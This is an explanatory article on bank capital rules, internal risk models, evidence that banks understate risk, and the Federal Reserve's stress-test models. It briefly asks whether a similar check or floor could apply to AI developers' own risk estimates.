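# Supervisory stress tests and output floors in bank regulation, and whether a floor could work for AI risk figures

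## Bank capital and the two ways of measuring risk

Bank capital regulation sets a minimum for how much of a bank's funding must come from its owners rather than from depositors and other lenders. The minimum rises with the riskiness of what the bank holds, so someone has to measure that risk. Since the late 1990s, many large banks have measured much of it themselves, using models their supervisors approve. Supervisory stress tests and output floors are two checks on the results. In a supervisory stress test, the supervisor sets or runs a projection of a bank's losses in a hypothetical recession. An output floor limits how far a bank's own figure for its total risk may fall below the figure from a standardized calculation.

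Most of the rules start with the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and bank supervisors from the main financial centers. Its standards have no legal force until national authorities write them into law. The Committee published its first set of standards, Basel I, in 1988 and its second, Basel II, in 2004. It drew up Basel III after the financial crisis of 2007–09 and completed it in 2017.

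### What capital is for

A bank pays for its loans and investments with deposits, other borrowing and capital. It owes its depositors and bondholders the full amount whatever happens to the loans, but makes no such promise to holders of capital. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) describes them as the first to bear the cost when a bank's assets fall in value. The strictest class of regulatory capital, common equity tier 1 (CET1), consists mainly of ordinary shares and retained earnings. Additional Tier 1 ranks below it and consists of instruments that convert into shares, or lose value, once the CET1 ratio drops to a set trigger. Tier 2 consists of weaker forms, such as subordinated loans.

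Some borrowers default every year, and a bank can forecast the average cost. It covers that cost through the interest it charges and the provisions it sets aside. Capital is for years when losses run far above the average. How bad a year it should cover is a choice. The Basel Committee's *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005) rejects holding enough capital to cover the loss of every loan at once as economically inefficient. It instead fixes a small probability that losses will exceed capital.

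A hypothetical bank has assets of 1,000, funded by 800 of deposits, 140 of other borrowing and 60 of capital, all of it CET1.

| Assets | Amount | Risk weight | Risk-weighted assets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government bonds rated AA− or better | 300 | 0% | 0 |
| Loans to companies rated AA− or better | 250 | 20% | 50 |
| Loans to large unrated companies | 450 | 100% | 450 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 500 |

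The third column lists risk weights, percentages that scale each exposure according to its risk. Multiplying each exposure by its risk weight and adding the results gives the bank's risk-weighted assets (RWA), which total 500 here. The capital ratio is capital divided by RWA, so this bank's ratio is 60/500, or 12%.

International standards require total capital of at least 8% of RWA, including CET1 of at least 4.5% of RWA. Banks must also hold a capital conservation buffer of 2.5% in CET1, and the largest banks carry further buffers. Ignoring those further buffers, the example bank needs 10.5% and has slightly more. If it writes off loans to unrated companies worth 15, its capital falls to 45, its RWA to 485, and its ratio to 9.3%. The bank still meets the minimum but has used part of its buffer, so it can operate normally but faces limits on dividends and bonuses. Depositors and bondholders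 would lose money only if the bank's total losses exceeded 60.

### Risk weights from the rulebook

The weights in the table come from the standardized approach, in which the rulebook fixes them. The Basel Committee's *CRE20 Standardised approach* gives a loan to a company a weight of 20% if a recognized agency rates the borrower AA− or better, 50% in the A range, 75% in the BBB range, 100% in the BB range and 150% below that. An unrated company gets 100%, unless it is small enough to qualify for separate treatment. In countries that do not allow agency ratings in regulation, banks apply 100% to most companies but may use 65% for those they judge to be "investment grade" if the company or its parent has securities listed on an exchange.

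The main attraction of this calculation is that anyone with the loan file can repeat it and get nearly the same answer. It is also crude, because a large unrated company with no debts and steady profits carries the same 100% risk weight as a struggling one. The struggling company will pay more interest, so a bank that looks only at return on capital will prefer to lend to it.

### Risk weights from a bank's own estimates

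The alternative is an internal model, a bank's own method of estimating risk, which it may use for capital requirements once its supervisor agrees. For loans, this is known in the Basel rules as the internal ratings-based approach, and it uses a few estimates. The probability of default (PD) is the chance that a borrower defaults within a year. The loss given default (LGD) is the share of the loan the bank loses if that happens, after selling any collateral. The exposure at default is how much the borrower will owe at that point. For a loan of 100 with a PD of 1% and an LGD of 40%, the expected loss is 1% × 40% × 100 = 0.40 a year.

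"Internal model" can suggest more freedom than banks have here. For credit risk, the bank supplies the estimates and the Basel Committee supplies the formula that converts them into a capital requirement K, as a share of the exposure:

K = LGD × [ N( (G(PD) + √R × G(0.999)) / √(1 − R) ) − PD ] × maturity adjustment

N is the standard normal distribution function and G is its inverse. R is a correlation, set by the Committee, that measures how strongly borrowers' fortunes move together with the economy. The N term converts the bank's average PD into the default rate in a year so bad that only one in a thousand is worse. Subtracting PD removes the expected loss, which provisions should already cover.

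With a PD of 1%, R is about 0.19 and the bad-year default rate is about 14%. At an LGD of 40%, a loan of 100 loses 5.6 in such a year. Subtracting the expected loss of 0.4 leaves 5.2, and the adjustment for a maturity of two and a half years raises this to 6.56. Multiplying by 12.5, the inverse of 8%, converts the result to RWA of 82.06.

The Basel Committee's *CRE99 Application guidance* lists the resulting weights for a range of PDs. For a loan of 100 to a large unrated company, with LGD held at 40% and maturity at 2.5 years, the two methods compare as follows.

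| Method | Bank's PD | Risk weight | Capital at 8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standardized approach | not used | 100% | 8.00 |
| Internal model | 2% | 102.09% | 8.17 |
| Internal model | 1% | 82.06% | 6.56 |
| Internal model | 0.5% | 61.88% | 4.95 |
| Internal model | 0.25% | 43.97% | 3.52 |
| Internal model | 0.05% | 17.47% | 1.40 |

At a PD of 2%, the loan needs slightly more capital under the model than under the standardized approach. But every cut in the PD estimate lowers the requirement. Cutting it from 1% to 0.5% reduces the required capital by about a quarter, and cutting it again to 0.25% reduces the remaining requirement by more than a quarter. LGD has a more direct effect, because K is proportional to it. For a residential mortgage with a PD of 1%, the Committee's illustrative risk weight is 56.40% at an LGD of 45% and 31.33% at an LGD of 25%.

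In the "foundation" version of the approach, banks estimate the PD for companies, while supervisors fix the LGD and the exposure. In the "advanced" version, banks estimate all three. *Do Not Blame Basel* (Arnal and Lannoo, 2026) points out that Basel III no longer allows the advanced version for loans to banks or to companies with annual revenue above €500 million.

### Why regulators let banks use models

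Basel I had only a few risk weights, and nearly every loan to a company carried a weight of 100%. In January 1996, the Basel Committee amended the accord to cover market risk, the risk of losses on traded securities and currencies. Large banks were already running statistical models of their trading losses, and the amendment let them use those models for the first time to calculate their capital requirements, with supervisory approval. Basel II extended the use of models to loans.

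One argument for internal models was that a bank with long records on its borrowers can distinguish safe companies from risky ones better than it could with a six-row table, and a capital requirement that follows the real risk removes the incentive to choose the risky ones. Another was that the models would improve management. Arnal and Lannoo describe a discipline effect, in which a bank has to build sound systems for collecting data and grading borrowers to win approval for its models. It has no such reason to build them under the standardized approach.

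In the 2004 text of Basel II, the Basel Committee planned to keep total capital in the system roughly level while offering "incentives to adopt the more advanced risk-sensitive approaches". The design therefore included somewhat lower capital requirements for banks that moved to models. Because a low modelled figure does not by itself indicate a problem, figures that understate risk are harder to spot.

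### The conflict of interest

Banks want to hold less capital because a reduction frees resources for profitable investment, as the Basel Committee acknowledged in 2005. If the bank with 450 of loans to unrated companies models those loans and everything else stays the same, a PD of 1% gives it an RWA of 419 and a capital ratio of 14.3%. A PD of 0.5% gives it an RWA of 328 and a ratio of 18.3%, with the same borrowers and the same 60 of capital. If its managers want a ratio of 12%, they need 39 of capital under the lower estimate instead of 50, and they can pay the difference out to shareholders or lend against it.

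An outsider would need a long time to prove the lower estimate wrong. Suppose the 450 is spread over 400 equal loans and the true PD is 1%. The bank would then average four defaults a year, against two if its own figure of 0.5% were right. Even if defaults were independent, chance would produce two or fewer in almost one year out of four. But defaults cluster in recessions, so several years in a row with few defaults are normal and are only weak evidence about PD.

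A bank has its own reasons to want good estimates, since a lender that underestimates its borrowers' risk will charge them too little. But this is only a partial restraint, because the bank saves capital at once, while the losses from an understated PD may come years later, and some of them fall on depositors or taxpayers. An analyst who has to choose between two defensible data periods, and knows which one the bank would prefer, can also understate a PD in good faith. Basel Committee studies, which Arnal and Lannoo summarize, have found that RWA differ between banks by more than real differences in their portfolios can explain.

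The average risk weight of the major UK banks has dropped by 7½ percentage points since the start of 2016. The Bank of England calculates that, because of this drop, the 14% benchmark it used until 2025 for Tier 1 capital (CET1 plus Additional Tier 1) came to about £60 billion less than it otherwise would have. The Bank attributes the drop to banks shifting to a less risky mix of assets, and it may well be right. But the capital ratio alone is not enough to confirm this, because more generous modelling would also have raised it.

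A leverage ratio avoids relying on risk weights by dividing capital by total exposures, with no adjustment for risk. For the example bank, this gives 60/1,000, or 6%. The UK minimum is 3.25%, with central bank reserves excluded from exposures. The Bank of England treats the ratio as protection against risk weights that turn out to be too low. Used alone, however, a leverage ratio repeats the fault of Basel I in a stronger form, because a government bond needs as much capital as a loan to a failing company.

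Regulators can also stop banks from using internal models. In March 2026 the US authorities proposed to remove internal models for credit risk from the capital rules for the largest banks, while keeping them for market risk. As of 1 December, Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, expected the central bank to approve the final rules by the end of the year (Schroeder 2026, *Bowman*).

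Where banks keep their own models, supervisors have two main responses. The first is to make their own estimate, as the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, does every year with a stress test run on its own models. The result helps determine how much capital each large bank must hold. Banks have long complained that they cannot see how those models work, and in September the Federal Reserve (2026) finalized changes to make the test more transparent and its results less volatile. The second is to keep the bank's estimate but limit how far it can lower the bank's capital requirement. The output floor in Basel III does this by stopping a bank's total RWA from falling below 72.5% of the standardized total.

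Companies that build advanced AI systems also estimate the risks of their own products, and a model is easier to release when the estimated likelihood or size of a harm is low. Could a regulator check these estimates against its own, as the Federal Reserve does with banks' losses? Or could it publish a standard schedule that assigns risk figures based on features it can verify, and forbid developers from reporting figures too far below those in the schedule?

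## Evidence that banks' own models understate risk

Banks have an incentive to report low risk figures, but this does not prove that they act on it. Researchers and supervisors have established that banks disagree about the risk of the same assets, but honest estimates could also differ, with some too high and some too low. Showing that the errors favor the banks requires either data on outcomes or a second set of estimates from people with less to gain.

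### How far banks disagree

For the Basel Committee's *Regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets in the banking book* (2013), 32 large international banks estimated the risk of the same hypothetical portfolios of loans to governments, banks and companies. Because every bank assessed the same borrowers, differences in the banks' own holdings could not affect the results. The Committee then calculated how each bank's estimates would change a benchmark capital ratio of 10%. Arnal and Lannoo report that the resulting ratios for 22 of the 32 banks were within one percentage point of the benchmark, while outliers differed from it by up to two points in either direction.

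Two percentage points either side of a 10% capital ratio is a large difference. A bank with capital of 10 has a ratio of 12% if its RWA are 83 and 8% if they are 125. The strictest bank would therefore need about 50% more capital than the most lenient one to reach the same ratio on the same loans.

The banks mostly agreed on which borrowers were riskier, but they disagreed on the level of the probabilities of default (PDs) and losses given default (LGDs). They agreed most on companies and least on governments, which rarely default, so banks have little data on them.

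Three years later, the Basel Committee's *Second report on risk-weighted assets in the banking book* (2016) covered actual loans to households and small businesses. Average risk weights for residential mortgages ran from 5% at one bank to 80% at another, according to Arnal and Lannoo. That range alone proves little, because one bank may lend half the value of a house and another nearly all of it. The Committee's comparison of banks' estimates with outcomes is more informative. Averaged across 35 banks, estimated probabilities of default were reasonably in line with actual default rates, but estimates of loss given default were less accurate. Individual banks' estimates were much further from actual outcomes. The Committee also found that some banks had no empirical support for their estimates of exposure at default, and that some had used data from an unrelated class of assets.

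The result for average probabilities of default is evidence against the claim that banks understate risk everywhere and by a wide margin. But a "reasonable relationship" is a loose standard that would not rule out a modest bias, or a large one at particular banks.

### German loans under two sets of rules

Germany's introduction of Basel II in 2007 allowed a sharper test. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021) studied 1,603 German banks in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*. Only 45 applied to use internal models, but these were large banks that made about half of the loans. The supervisor approved their models portfolio by portfolio, over as long as five years, and loans awaiting approval stayed on the standardized approach. To win approval, the banks had to report probabilities of default (PDs) for those loans too. The same bank was therefore reporting some PDs that set its capital requirement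 and others that had no effect on it.

The central bank's credit register records every loan relationship of at least €1.5 million. Its data for the 45 banks from 2008 to 2012 showed the following.

| | Loans still on the standardized approach | Loans on internal models |
|---|---|---|
| Average reported PD | 2.6% | 1.8% |
| Actual default rate, lowest and highest year | 1.9% to 2.6% | 2.1% to 3.0% |
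| Average risk weight under the model formula | 59% | 49% |
| Average interest rate | 7.9% | 8.8% |

The PDs that affected capital were too low in all five years. The others matched defaults closely in 2008 and were slightly too high afterwards.

Because the two groups of loans might contain different kinds of company, Behn and colleagues looked at firms that borrowed from at least two of the 45 banks, where one bank already had approval for the relevant model and another was still waiting. For the same firm in the same year, the PDs were 22% to 29% lower where the model set the capital requirement. At the median PD of 0.38%, correcting an error of that size would raise the capital for an unsecured loan of 100 from 5.19 to between 5.85 and 6.09.

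They estimate a much larger total shortfall. If the banks had used actual default rates in place of their PDs, they would have needed €34.7 billion more capital, or 76% more than they had to hold against the unsecured part of these loans. About 70% of the shortfall came from the quarter of loans with the lowest PDs. The banks gave these loans an average PD of 0.06%, but 0.53% defaulted. Under the formula, required capital rises fastest at low PDs, so underestimates there reduce it the most. The 76% calls for some caution because it treats default rates from a period that began with a recession as the right ones. The gap of 22% to 29% does not have this problem, since it compares two estimates for the same firm in the same year.

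Behn and colleagues found no significant change in PDs when existing lending relationships moved to a bank's newly approved model. The bias was in new business. PDs for loans made in the 12 months after the reform underestimated defaults in 2009 by 0.8 percentage points more than PDs for loans made in the 12 months before it, and in 2010 by 1 point more. A supervisor would notice a sudden cut in PDs across an old portfolio much more easily than a loan officer leaving a doubt about a new borrower's management out of the file.

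Bias in new loans could also have a more innocent explanation. If a firm borrows from whichever bank is most optimistic about it, new loans will carry PDs that are too low even if no bank deliberately lowers its estimates. The authors accept that this "winner's curse" may have played a part, but they cite interest rates as evidence that it is not the whole explanation. Rates were higher on the loans with lower PDs, even for the same firm in the same year, and lenders who really thought these borrowers safer would have had no reason to charge them more. However, the interest rate data cover only a small part of the sample, and the authors had to infer the rates from repayment records and company accounts. Their other evidence on motive, which does not rely on interest rates, is that among banks with approved models, those with less capital reported lower PDs for the same firm.

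### American banks that share a loan

In a syndicated loan, several banks lend to one borrower under a single agreement, so each has to estimate the same borrower's probability of default (PD). US supervisors collect these estimates every quarter. *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2014) used them to compare 15 banks across 14,870 loans from 2010 to 2013. It measured how far each bank's PD for a loan was from the median among the banks reporting on that loan. One bank's PDs were on average 25% below the median, and another's were 69% above it.

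Banks with less capital tended to report less risk. Banks with a Tier 1 ratio one percentage point lower reported default probabilities about 7 basis points (0.07 percentage points) lower. Over whole loan portfolios, the gap between weakly and strongly capitalized banks reached about 100 basis points, which Plosser and Santos calculate could change the risk-weighted assets of a typical loan by 33%. In their presentation slides, they give a possible reduction of up to 20%, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size. *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2018), the journal version, keeps the main finding.

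Low probabilities of default (PDs) cannot have caused the low capital ratios, since they push the ratio up. Poor modelling skill would produce errors in both directions. A bank willing to take more risk might both hold little capital and be optimistic about its borrowers, but the pattern persists within the same bank over time. It is also stronger for private companies, where there is less public information to check the bank's estimates against. The PDs of weakly capitalized banks were also worse at explaining the interest rates those banks charged, which suggests that their loan officers had information that the PDs did not reflect.

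Unlike the German design, this one compares each bank only with other banks and not with actual defaults, so it cannot show whether the weakly capitalized banks were too optimistic or the others too cautious. Some of the 15 banks were also still on a trial run, during which their PDs did not yet set their capital requirements.

Firestone and Rezende (2013), in *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?*, studied syndicated loans at nine large US banks and got a somewhat different result. Only a few of the banks set probabilities of default (PDs) systematically above or below the median, but many did so with loss given default (LGD). Differences in LGD are harder to interpret because one bank may really be better than another at recovering money from a failed borrower. Plosser and Santos found no link between a bank's LGDs and its capital.

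The German and American studies both use the shape of the capital formula to support their findings, and this part of their evidence deserves less weight. Behn and colleagues found the most understatement among the safest borrowers, and explained that a small cut in PD saves the most capital there. Plosser and Santos found the link between understatement and low bank capital strongest among risky borrowers, where they said a bank needs a bigger cut to save the same amount. Both patterns may be real, since the two teams measured different things. But if the same formula can explain either pattern, neither is much evidence that banks understated risk to save capital.

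### Trading models and backtesting

Banks usually measure the risk of the securities and derivatives they trade with value at risk (VaR). A one-day VaR of 50 million at the 99% level means that the bank expects to lose more than 50 million on only one trading day in 100. The bank can calculate its actual gain or loss from market prices every evening, so a supervisor can count the days on which losses exceeded the VaR, which are called exceptions. Comparing a model's past predictions with actual outcomes is called backtesting.

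*The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) studies a period when a bank's capital requirement was a ten-day VaR times a multiplier. A bank with four exceptions or fewer in the past year was in the green zone, with a multiplier of 3. Five to nine exceptions put it in the yellow zone, where the multiplier rose and the supervisor looked more closely. Ten or more put it in the red zone, with a multiplier of 4.

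Even with daily data, the test makes many mistakes. Over 250 independent trading days, an accurate model produces 2.5 exceptions on average, but by chance it will produce five or more in about 11% of years. A model that produces exceptions at twice the intended rate will still stay in the green zone in about 44% of years. A bank that understates its VaR can therefore hold less capital today and face a possible penalty some quarters later. This is most attractive to a bank that is short of capital now and expects to have more by then.

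Begley and colleagues tested this on 497 quarterly observations of large banks in the United States, Europe and Canada between 2002 and 2013. When a bank's equity was one standard deviation lower at the start of a quarter, it had 1.17 more exceptions in that quarter, against an average of 0.54. A riskier trading book cannot explain this, because an accurate VaR would rise with the risk and keep exceptions at about 0.63 a quarter.

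The bias varied over time. From 2002 to 2006 the banks averaged only 0.09 exceptions a quarter, so their VaRs were, if anything, too high. From 2007 to 2009 the average was 1.52. Perhaps the banks with the worst models also lost the most capital in the crisis, in which case low equity and exceptions would go together even if no bank deliberately underreported its risk. To separate the explanations, the authors compared banks just on either side of the line between the green and yellow zones. Those just over it had almost five times as many exceptions in the next quarter as those just under it. A model with five exceptions may well be somewhat worse than one with four, but hardly by that much. The authors think a bank in the yellow zone has less to lose from further exceptions because it already faces most of the extra scrutiny. If so, the penalty schedule weakened a bank's incentive to report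 honestly just after it had shown signs of trouble.

They also found a likely way that banks understated risk. A bank's VaR should rise when markets have been volatile, but it rose by less when the bank was short of equity. Banks choose how their models estimate volatility, so they could have lowered their VaR without breaking a rule.

### The London Whale

The best-known case of a convenient model change was at JPMorgan Chase, the largest US bank, in 2012. Its Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's surplus deposits, had built up a very large position in credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies default. Bruno Iksil traded the position from London, and other traders called him the London Whale. In January 2012 the position pushed the office's VaR over its limit and the whole bank's VaR over its own. The bank temporarily raised the limit, and at the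 end of the month it introduced a new VaR model for the office that cut the reported figure by about half. This ended the breach even though the position had not shrunk, and the traders kept adding to it.

The new model ran on spreadsheets into which staff copied data by hand. One formula was meant to divide the change in a rate by the average of the old and new rates, but it divided by their sum instead. The sum is twice the average, so the formula halved the measured change and understated the market's volatility. In May the bank dropped the model and restated the office's average VaR for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million. Trading losses came to about $6.2 billion, according to Begley and colleagues.

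The bank had set the limit in this case itself, and the faulty formula seems to have been an accident. This makes the case more useful for thinking about bias, because it shows that a model can understate risk without anyone planning to deceive. The office thought its old model was too conservative and wanted one that gave lower figures, so when the new model did, few people had a reason to ask why. If the mistake had doubled the VaR instead, it would have made the breach worse, and someone would probably have checked the spreadsheet that week.

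### What inspectors found in Europe

The European Central Bank (ECB) supervises the largest banks in the euro area. In 2016 it began a review of their internal models, which included 200 on-site investigations at 65 banks between 2017 and 2019 (ECB, 2021). The inspectors made more than 5,000 findings of non-compliance, and the ECB judged about a third of them to have a material effect. After the corrections it ordered, the RWA calculated with the investigated models rose by 12%, or about €275 billion, according to the ECB. Arnal and Lannoo put the effect on CET1 ratios at about 0.7 percentage points.

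Reuters' *ECB finds top euro zone banks underreport risk* (2021) presented this as banks undercounting their risky assets, for example by underestimating losses when a borrower fails. Random errors would have largely canceled out, so a net increase of 12% points to bias. But some of the 12% probably arose because the inspectors were checking whether models complied with the rules, and a supervisor has more reason to make a bank raise a low estimate than lower a high one. The review may also have missed some optimism about new borrowers, of the kind the German data revealed, because such optimism need not break any rule that an inspector can check.

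The ECB let the banks keep their models but attached conditions to some of them. Arnal and Lannoo point out that risk-weighted assets still varied materially between banks afterwards, which is their main argument for adding an output floor to model-by-model supervision.

### How much real differences explain

Banks have long replied that much of the variation is legitimate, and they are partly right. The Basel Committee concluded in 2013 that most of the variation in average RWA came from differences in what banks owned, as the rules intend. BNP Paribas (2013), a large French bank, blamed much of the rest on inconsistent supervision, uneven adoption of the Basel framework and national accounting standards. Some disagreement also reflects real uncertainty. Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues, in *Banking on Disagreement*, found that US lenders disagree more about larger loans, and that greater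 disagreement goes with higher interest rates even after allowing for borrower and loan risk.

Identical figures would not show that banks' models are sound either. The European Banking Authority staff paper *Time to go beyond RWA variability for IRB banks* counts it as an error when two banks with different risks hold the same capital, just as when two banks with the same risk hold different amounts. BNP Paribas warned that pressure to converge could lead to herding. Plosser and Santos similarly worry that a bank that expects to be compared with its peers may report what it thinks they will report.

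The comparisons differ in how well they deal with the banks' reply.

| Comparison | Removes differences in assets? | Removes differences in national practice? | Checks estimates against outcomes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basel Committee, hypothetical portfolios | Yes | No | No |
| Basel Committee, retail loans | No | No | Yes |
| Behn and colleagues | Yes, same firm and year | Yes, one country | Yes |
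| Plosser and Santos | Yes, same loan | Partly, all report to US supervisors | No |
| Begley and colleagues | Mostly, an accurate VaR adjusts for them | Mostly, by following each bank over time | Yes |

The wide range of mortgage risk weights, which critics of internal models often cite, is therefore some of the weakest evidence for bias. The German study is the strongest. Two banks under the same supervisor gave the same firm different probabilities of default in the same year, and the lower estimate came from the bank whose capital requirement it reduced. Portfolio mix and national practice cannot explain that difference. The study covers only company loans in Germany more than a decade ago, and the rules have tightened since. But banks still have an incentive to understate risk, including when they project their own losses in stress tests.

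### Why anyone could run these tests

All of this work depended on unusual data. Large companies borrow from several banks at once, and a PD describes the borrower, so two banks' PDs for the same firm should agree. Central banks had required lenders to report their estimates in a common format, in Germany even for loans where the estimates did not yet affect capital requirements. Enough borrowers then defaulted to test those estimates. The German sample contains 237,985 yearly observations of loans on internal models. Behn and colleagues suggest that supervisors missed a bias this large partly because a supervisor who approves one model at one bank sees a small fraction of that data. Supervisors also did not have the loans' interest rates.

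These methods stop working where defaults are rare. In the 2013 exercise, banks disagreed most about the risk of governments, and too few governments had defaulted to show which banks were right. An AI developer's estimate of the chance that its model will contribute to a catastrophe is even harder to check, since there may be no past cases to count and no second company assessing the same model.

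## How the Federal Reserve's stress-test models work

In early 2009, large US banks reported capital ratios well above the minimum, but investors did not trust the banks' own loss estimates, and share prices suggested that some of the banks might fail. The Federal Reserve and the other US bank supervisors responded with the first supervisory stress test, the Supervisory Capital Assessment Program. It covered 19 institutions and estimated how much each would lose by the end of 2010 if the recession was worse than forecasters expected. That May, the supervisors published the results for each bank and told ten of the 19 to raise a total of $75 billion.

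Investors had several reasons to believe these figures. Supervisors could see loan records that outsiders could not, and they applied the same scenario to every bank. They also published projected loss rates for each type of loan, which analysts could compare with their own estimates. More than half of the banks fell short, so supervisors did not appear to be hiding losses. The Treasury had also promised to provide any capital that a bank could not raise from investors. Without that promise, supervisors would have had a reason to understate losses, because announcing a shortfall that nobody could fill might have started a run.

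This first estimate was less independent than later ones because supervisors started with the banks' own loss projections and adjusted them after comparing them with benchmarks and with other banks' figures. Nine of the ten banks met their targets without new money from the Treasury; the exception was the car lender GMAC. The Federal Reserve's *Accessibility Tables* (2026) show that common equity at the banks in today's test rose from 5.2% of RWA in the first quarter of 2009 to 7.9% in the fourth.

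### Bank data and the scenario

Congress made the test a legal requirement in 2010, and the Federal Reserve gradually built its own models to replace the banks' projections. The Fed now projects each bank's capital ratio through a hypothetical nine-quarter recession. Banks with at least $100 billion of assets take part, the largest every year and the others every second year.

Banks submit the data for the models on standard forms. For each corporate loan above $1 million, they report the borrower's industry and country, the bank's own rating, the collateral, and how much of the loan the borrower has drawn. For each mortgage, they report the borrower's credit score, the loan's size relative to the value of the house, and whether payments are up to date. Banks with large trading operations also report their positions and how much the value of those positions would change if market prices moved.

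The Federal Reserve then writes one scenario for all banks. It based this year's test on a severe global recession with the following features (Federal Reserve, 2026).

| Variable | Change in the 2026 scenario |
|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | Up 5.5 points, to 10% |
| Real GDP | Down 4.6% from peak to trough |
| House prices | Down 30% |
| Commercial property prices | Down 39% |
| Share prices | Down 58% |
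| Extra yield on BBB-rated corporate bonds over Treasuries | Up 4.7 points, to 5.7% |
| Ten-year Treasury yield | Down 1.8 points, to 2.3% |

The Federal Reserve designs its scenarios to counteract the economic cycle, not to forecast the economy. Unemployment peaks at 10% in both the 2025 and 2026 scenarios, for example, so it rises more when the economy starts out stronger.

### The corporate loan model

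More than a dozen models turn the scenario into loan losses. For most types of loan, the Federal Reserve's *Descriptions of Supervisory Models* gives the loss in quarter t as:

Loss(t) = PD(t) × LGD(t) × EAD(t)

EAD is the exposure at default. Banks estimate the same three quantities for the Basel formula, but here the Federal Reserve estimates them itself, and PD is the chance of default in a given quarter of the recession.

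The Federal Reserve assigns each corporate loan a starting probability of default (PD). If the borrower's shares trade publicly, the PD comes from a model that links the firm's value to its credit risk. Other borrowers get the average PD for firms in the same industry, country and rating category.

The second step moves this PD through the recession. The Federal Reserve has estimated how PDs in each group of borrowers changed in the past when economic conditions changed:

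ΔPD(t) = f(Z(t))

Z(t) stands for changes in variables such as unemployment, GDP growth and corporate bond spreads. The model applies the resulting change to every loan in the group.

The LGD starts from a value that depends on the business line and on whether the loan is secured, and then moves with the PD. For a credit line, the exposure also has to allow for the tendency of firms in trouble to borrow more before they default:

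EAD = amount drawn + LEQ × (amount committed − amount drawn)

LEQ is the share of unused credit that a defaulting borrower is likely to draw, based on past defaults. If a firm has drawn $4 million of a $10 million line and LEQ is 50%, the exposure is $7 million. With a PD of 1% for the quarter and an LGD of 40%, the projected loss is $28,000. If the recession later raises the PD to 3% and the LGD to 45%, the projected loss for that quarter is $94,500.

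The Federal Reserve's *2025 Supervisory Stress Test Methodology* (2025) lists this model's results for groups of real loans. Under the 2024 scenario, the average losses over nine quarters on loans to companies outside finance were as follows.

| Borrower's rating | Secured loans | Unsecured loans |
|---|---|---|
| Investment grade (BBB or better) | 1.2% | 1.3% |
| Below investment grade | 8.3% | 6.9% |

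Secured loans to weaker companies lose more than unsecured ones, probably because banks ask their riskiest borrowers for collateral. About 30% of the secured loans in the lower row are rated B or worse, compared with 21% of the unsecured ones.

The rating matters far more than the collateral. For private companies, the Federal Reserve uses the bank's internal rating and converts it to a common scale with a table that the bank also provides. This is a weakness because Plosser and Santos found that the link between low bank capital and low reported PDs was strongest for private companies. A bank can still lower its projected loss by rating a private company BB when it deserves a B, but it can't choose the PD that goes with a BB rating, which removes much of the freedom it has under the Basel formula.

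### Mortgages and commercial property

The mortgage model follows each loan from one payment status to another. A loan that is up to date can become impaired (90 to 179 days late) or be paid off. An impaired loan can recover, be paid off or default. Five equations give the chance of each move in a quarter, using the borrower's credit score, the size of the loan relative to the house's value, and local unemployment and house prices. Two more models estimate how long the lender would take to sell the house and how much the lender would lose.

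For commercial property, the LGD formula is simple enough to work by hand:

LGD = 1 − V/C, or zero if V is larger than C

V is the value of the property at default, including a discount for a distressed sale, and C is the committed balance of the loan. For example, a bank might have a loan of 70 on a building worth 100, with a distressed-sale discount of 10%. If prices fall by 30%, as in the 2025 scenario, the building sells for 63 and the bank loses 10% of the loan. If they fall by 39%, as in the 2026 scenario, it sells for about 55 and the bank loses about 22%. The loss more than doubles when prices fall by nine more points, so the choice of scenario can matter as much as the model.

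### Trading losses, operational losses and revenue

Banks with large trading books face a separate market shock, a set of sudden price changes that the Federal Reserve applies to the positions they held on one date (17 October 2025 for the 2026 test). The Federal Reserve's *Overview of Modeling Framework* explains that the whole loss is booked in the first quarter because markets can collapse at any time. Banks with substantial trading or custody businesses must also absorb the default of the trading partner whose failure would cost them most, with an assumed recovery of 10%.

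Operational losses come from events such as fraud, lawsuits and computer failures. The Federal Reserve projects each bank's losses by averaging two estimates. The first uses a regression that links the industry's total losses to economic conditions, then divides the total among banks by size. The second simulates how often such events happen and how much each one costs, using the bank's own history for ordinary losses and the industry's for rare, very large ones.

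The last major part is revenue before loan losses. The Federal Reserve divides it into 23 items of income and expense and projects 18 of them by regression. Most of these regressions combine interest rates and other scenario variables with the bank's average result over the past four quarters and a term for its longer-run performance. For two of the remaining items, the Federal Reserve uses the bank's median over the past eight quarters, whatever the scenario. A good year for a bank therefore raises the revenue the Federal Reserve projects for it in a recession.

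### From the lowest point to a capital requirement

For each quarter, the Federal Reserve adds revenue to the bank's capital, subtracts losses, and adjusts for tax. Provisions must cover current loan losses and those expected over the next four quarters, so capital usually falls early and recovers later. The Federal Reserve holds the bank's balance sheet and risk-weighted assets (RWA) roughly constant, assuming that the bank keeps lending. It calculates RWA using the standardized approach, so a bank cannot improve its result by using an internal model with low risk weights.

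The hypothetical bank from the first section has capital of 60 and RWA of 500. At the loss rates in the table above for unsecured loans, its 700 of corporate loans would lose about 34 over nine quarters. At the 2026 average of 3% of assets, its revenue before loan losses would be 30. If we ignore tax and invent the timing, its path could look like this.

| | Start | End of quarter 4 | End of quarter 9 |
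|---|---|---|---|
| Total revenue so far | 0 | 12 | 30 |
| Total loan-loss provisions so far | 0 | 26 | 34 |
| CET1 capital | 60 | 46 | 56 |
| CET1 ratio | 12.0% | 9.2% | 11.2% |

Only the lowest point counts towards the requirement. Since 2020, the Federal Reserve has used it to set each bank's stress capital buffer, which is the larger of:

- 2.5%
- starting CET1 ratio − lowest projected CET1 ratio + (four quarters of planned common dividends ÷ RWA)

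The formula includes dividends because the projection assumes that the bank pays none on its ordinary shares. If the example bank plans to pay 2 over four quarters, or 0.4% of RWA, its buffer is 12.0 − 9.2 + 0.4 = 3.2%. Adding the minimum of 4.5% gives a CET1 requirement of 7.7%, or 38.5 of capital. The largest banks also have a surcharge. A bank that falls below its total requirement faces the usual limits on dividends and bonuses.

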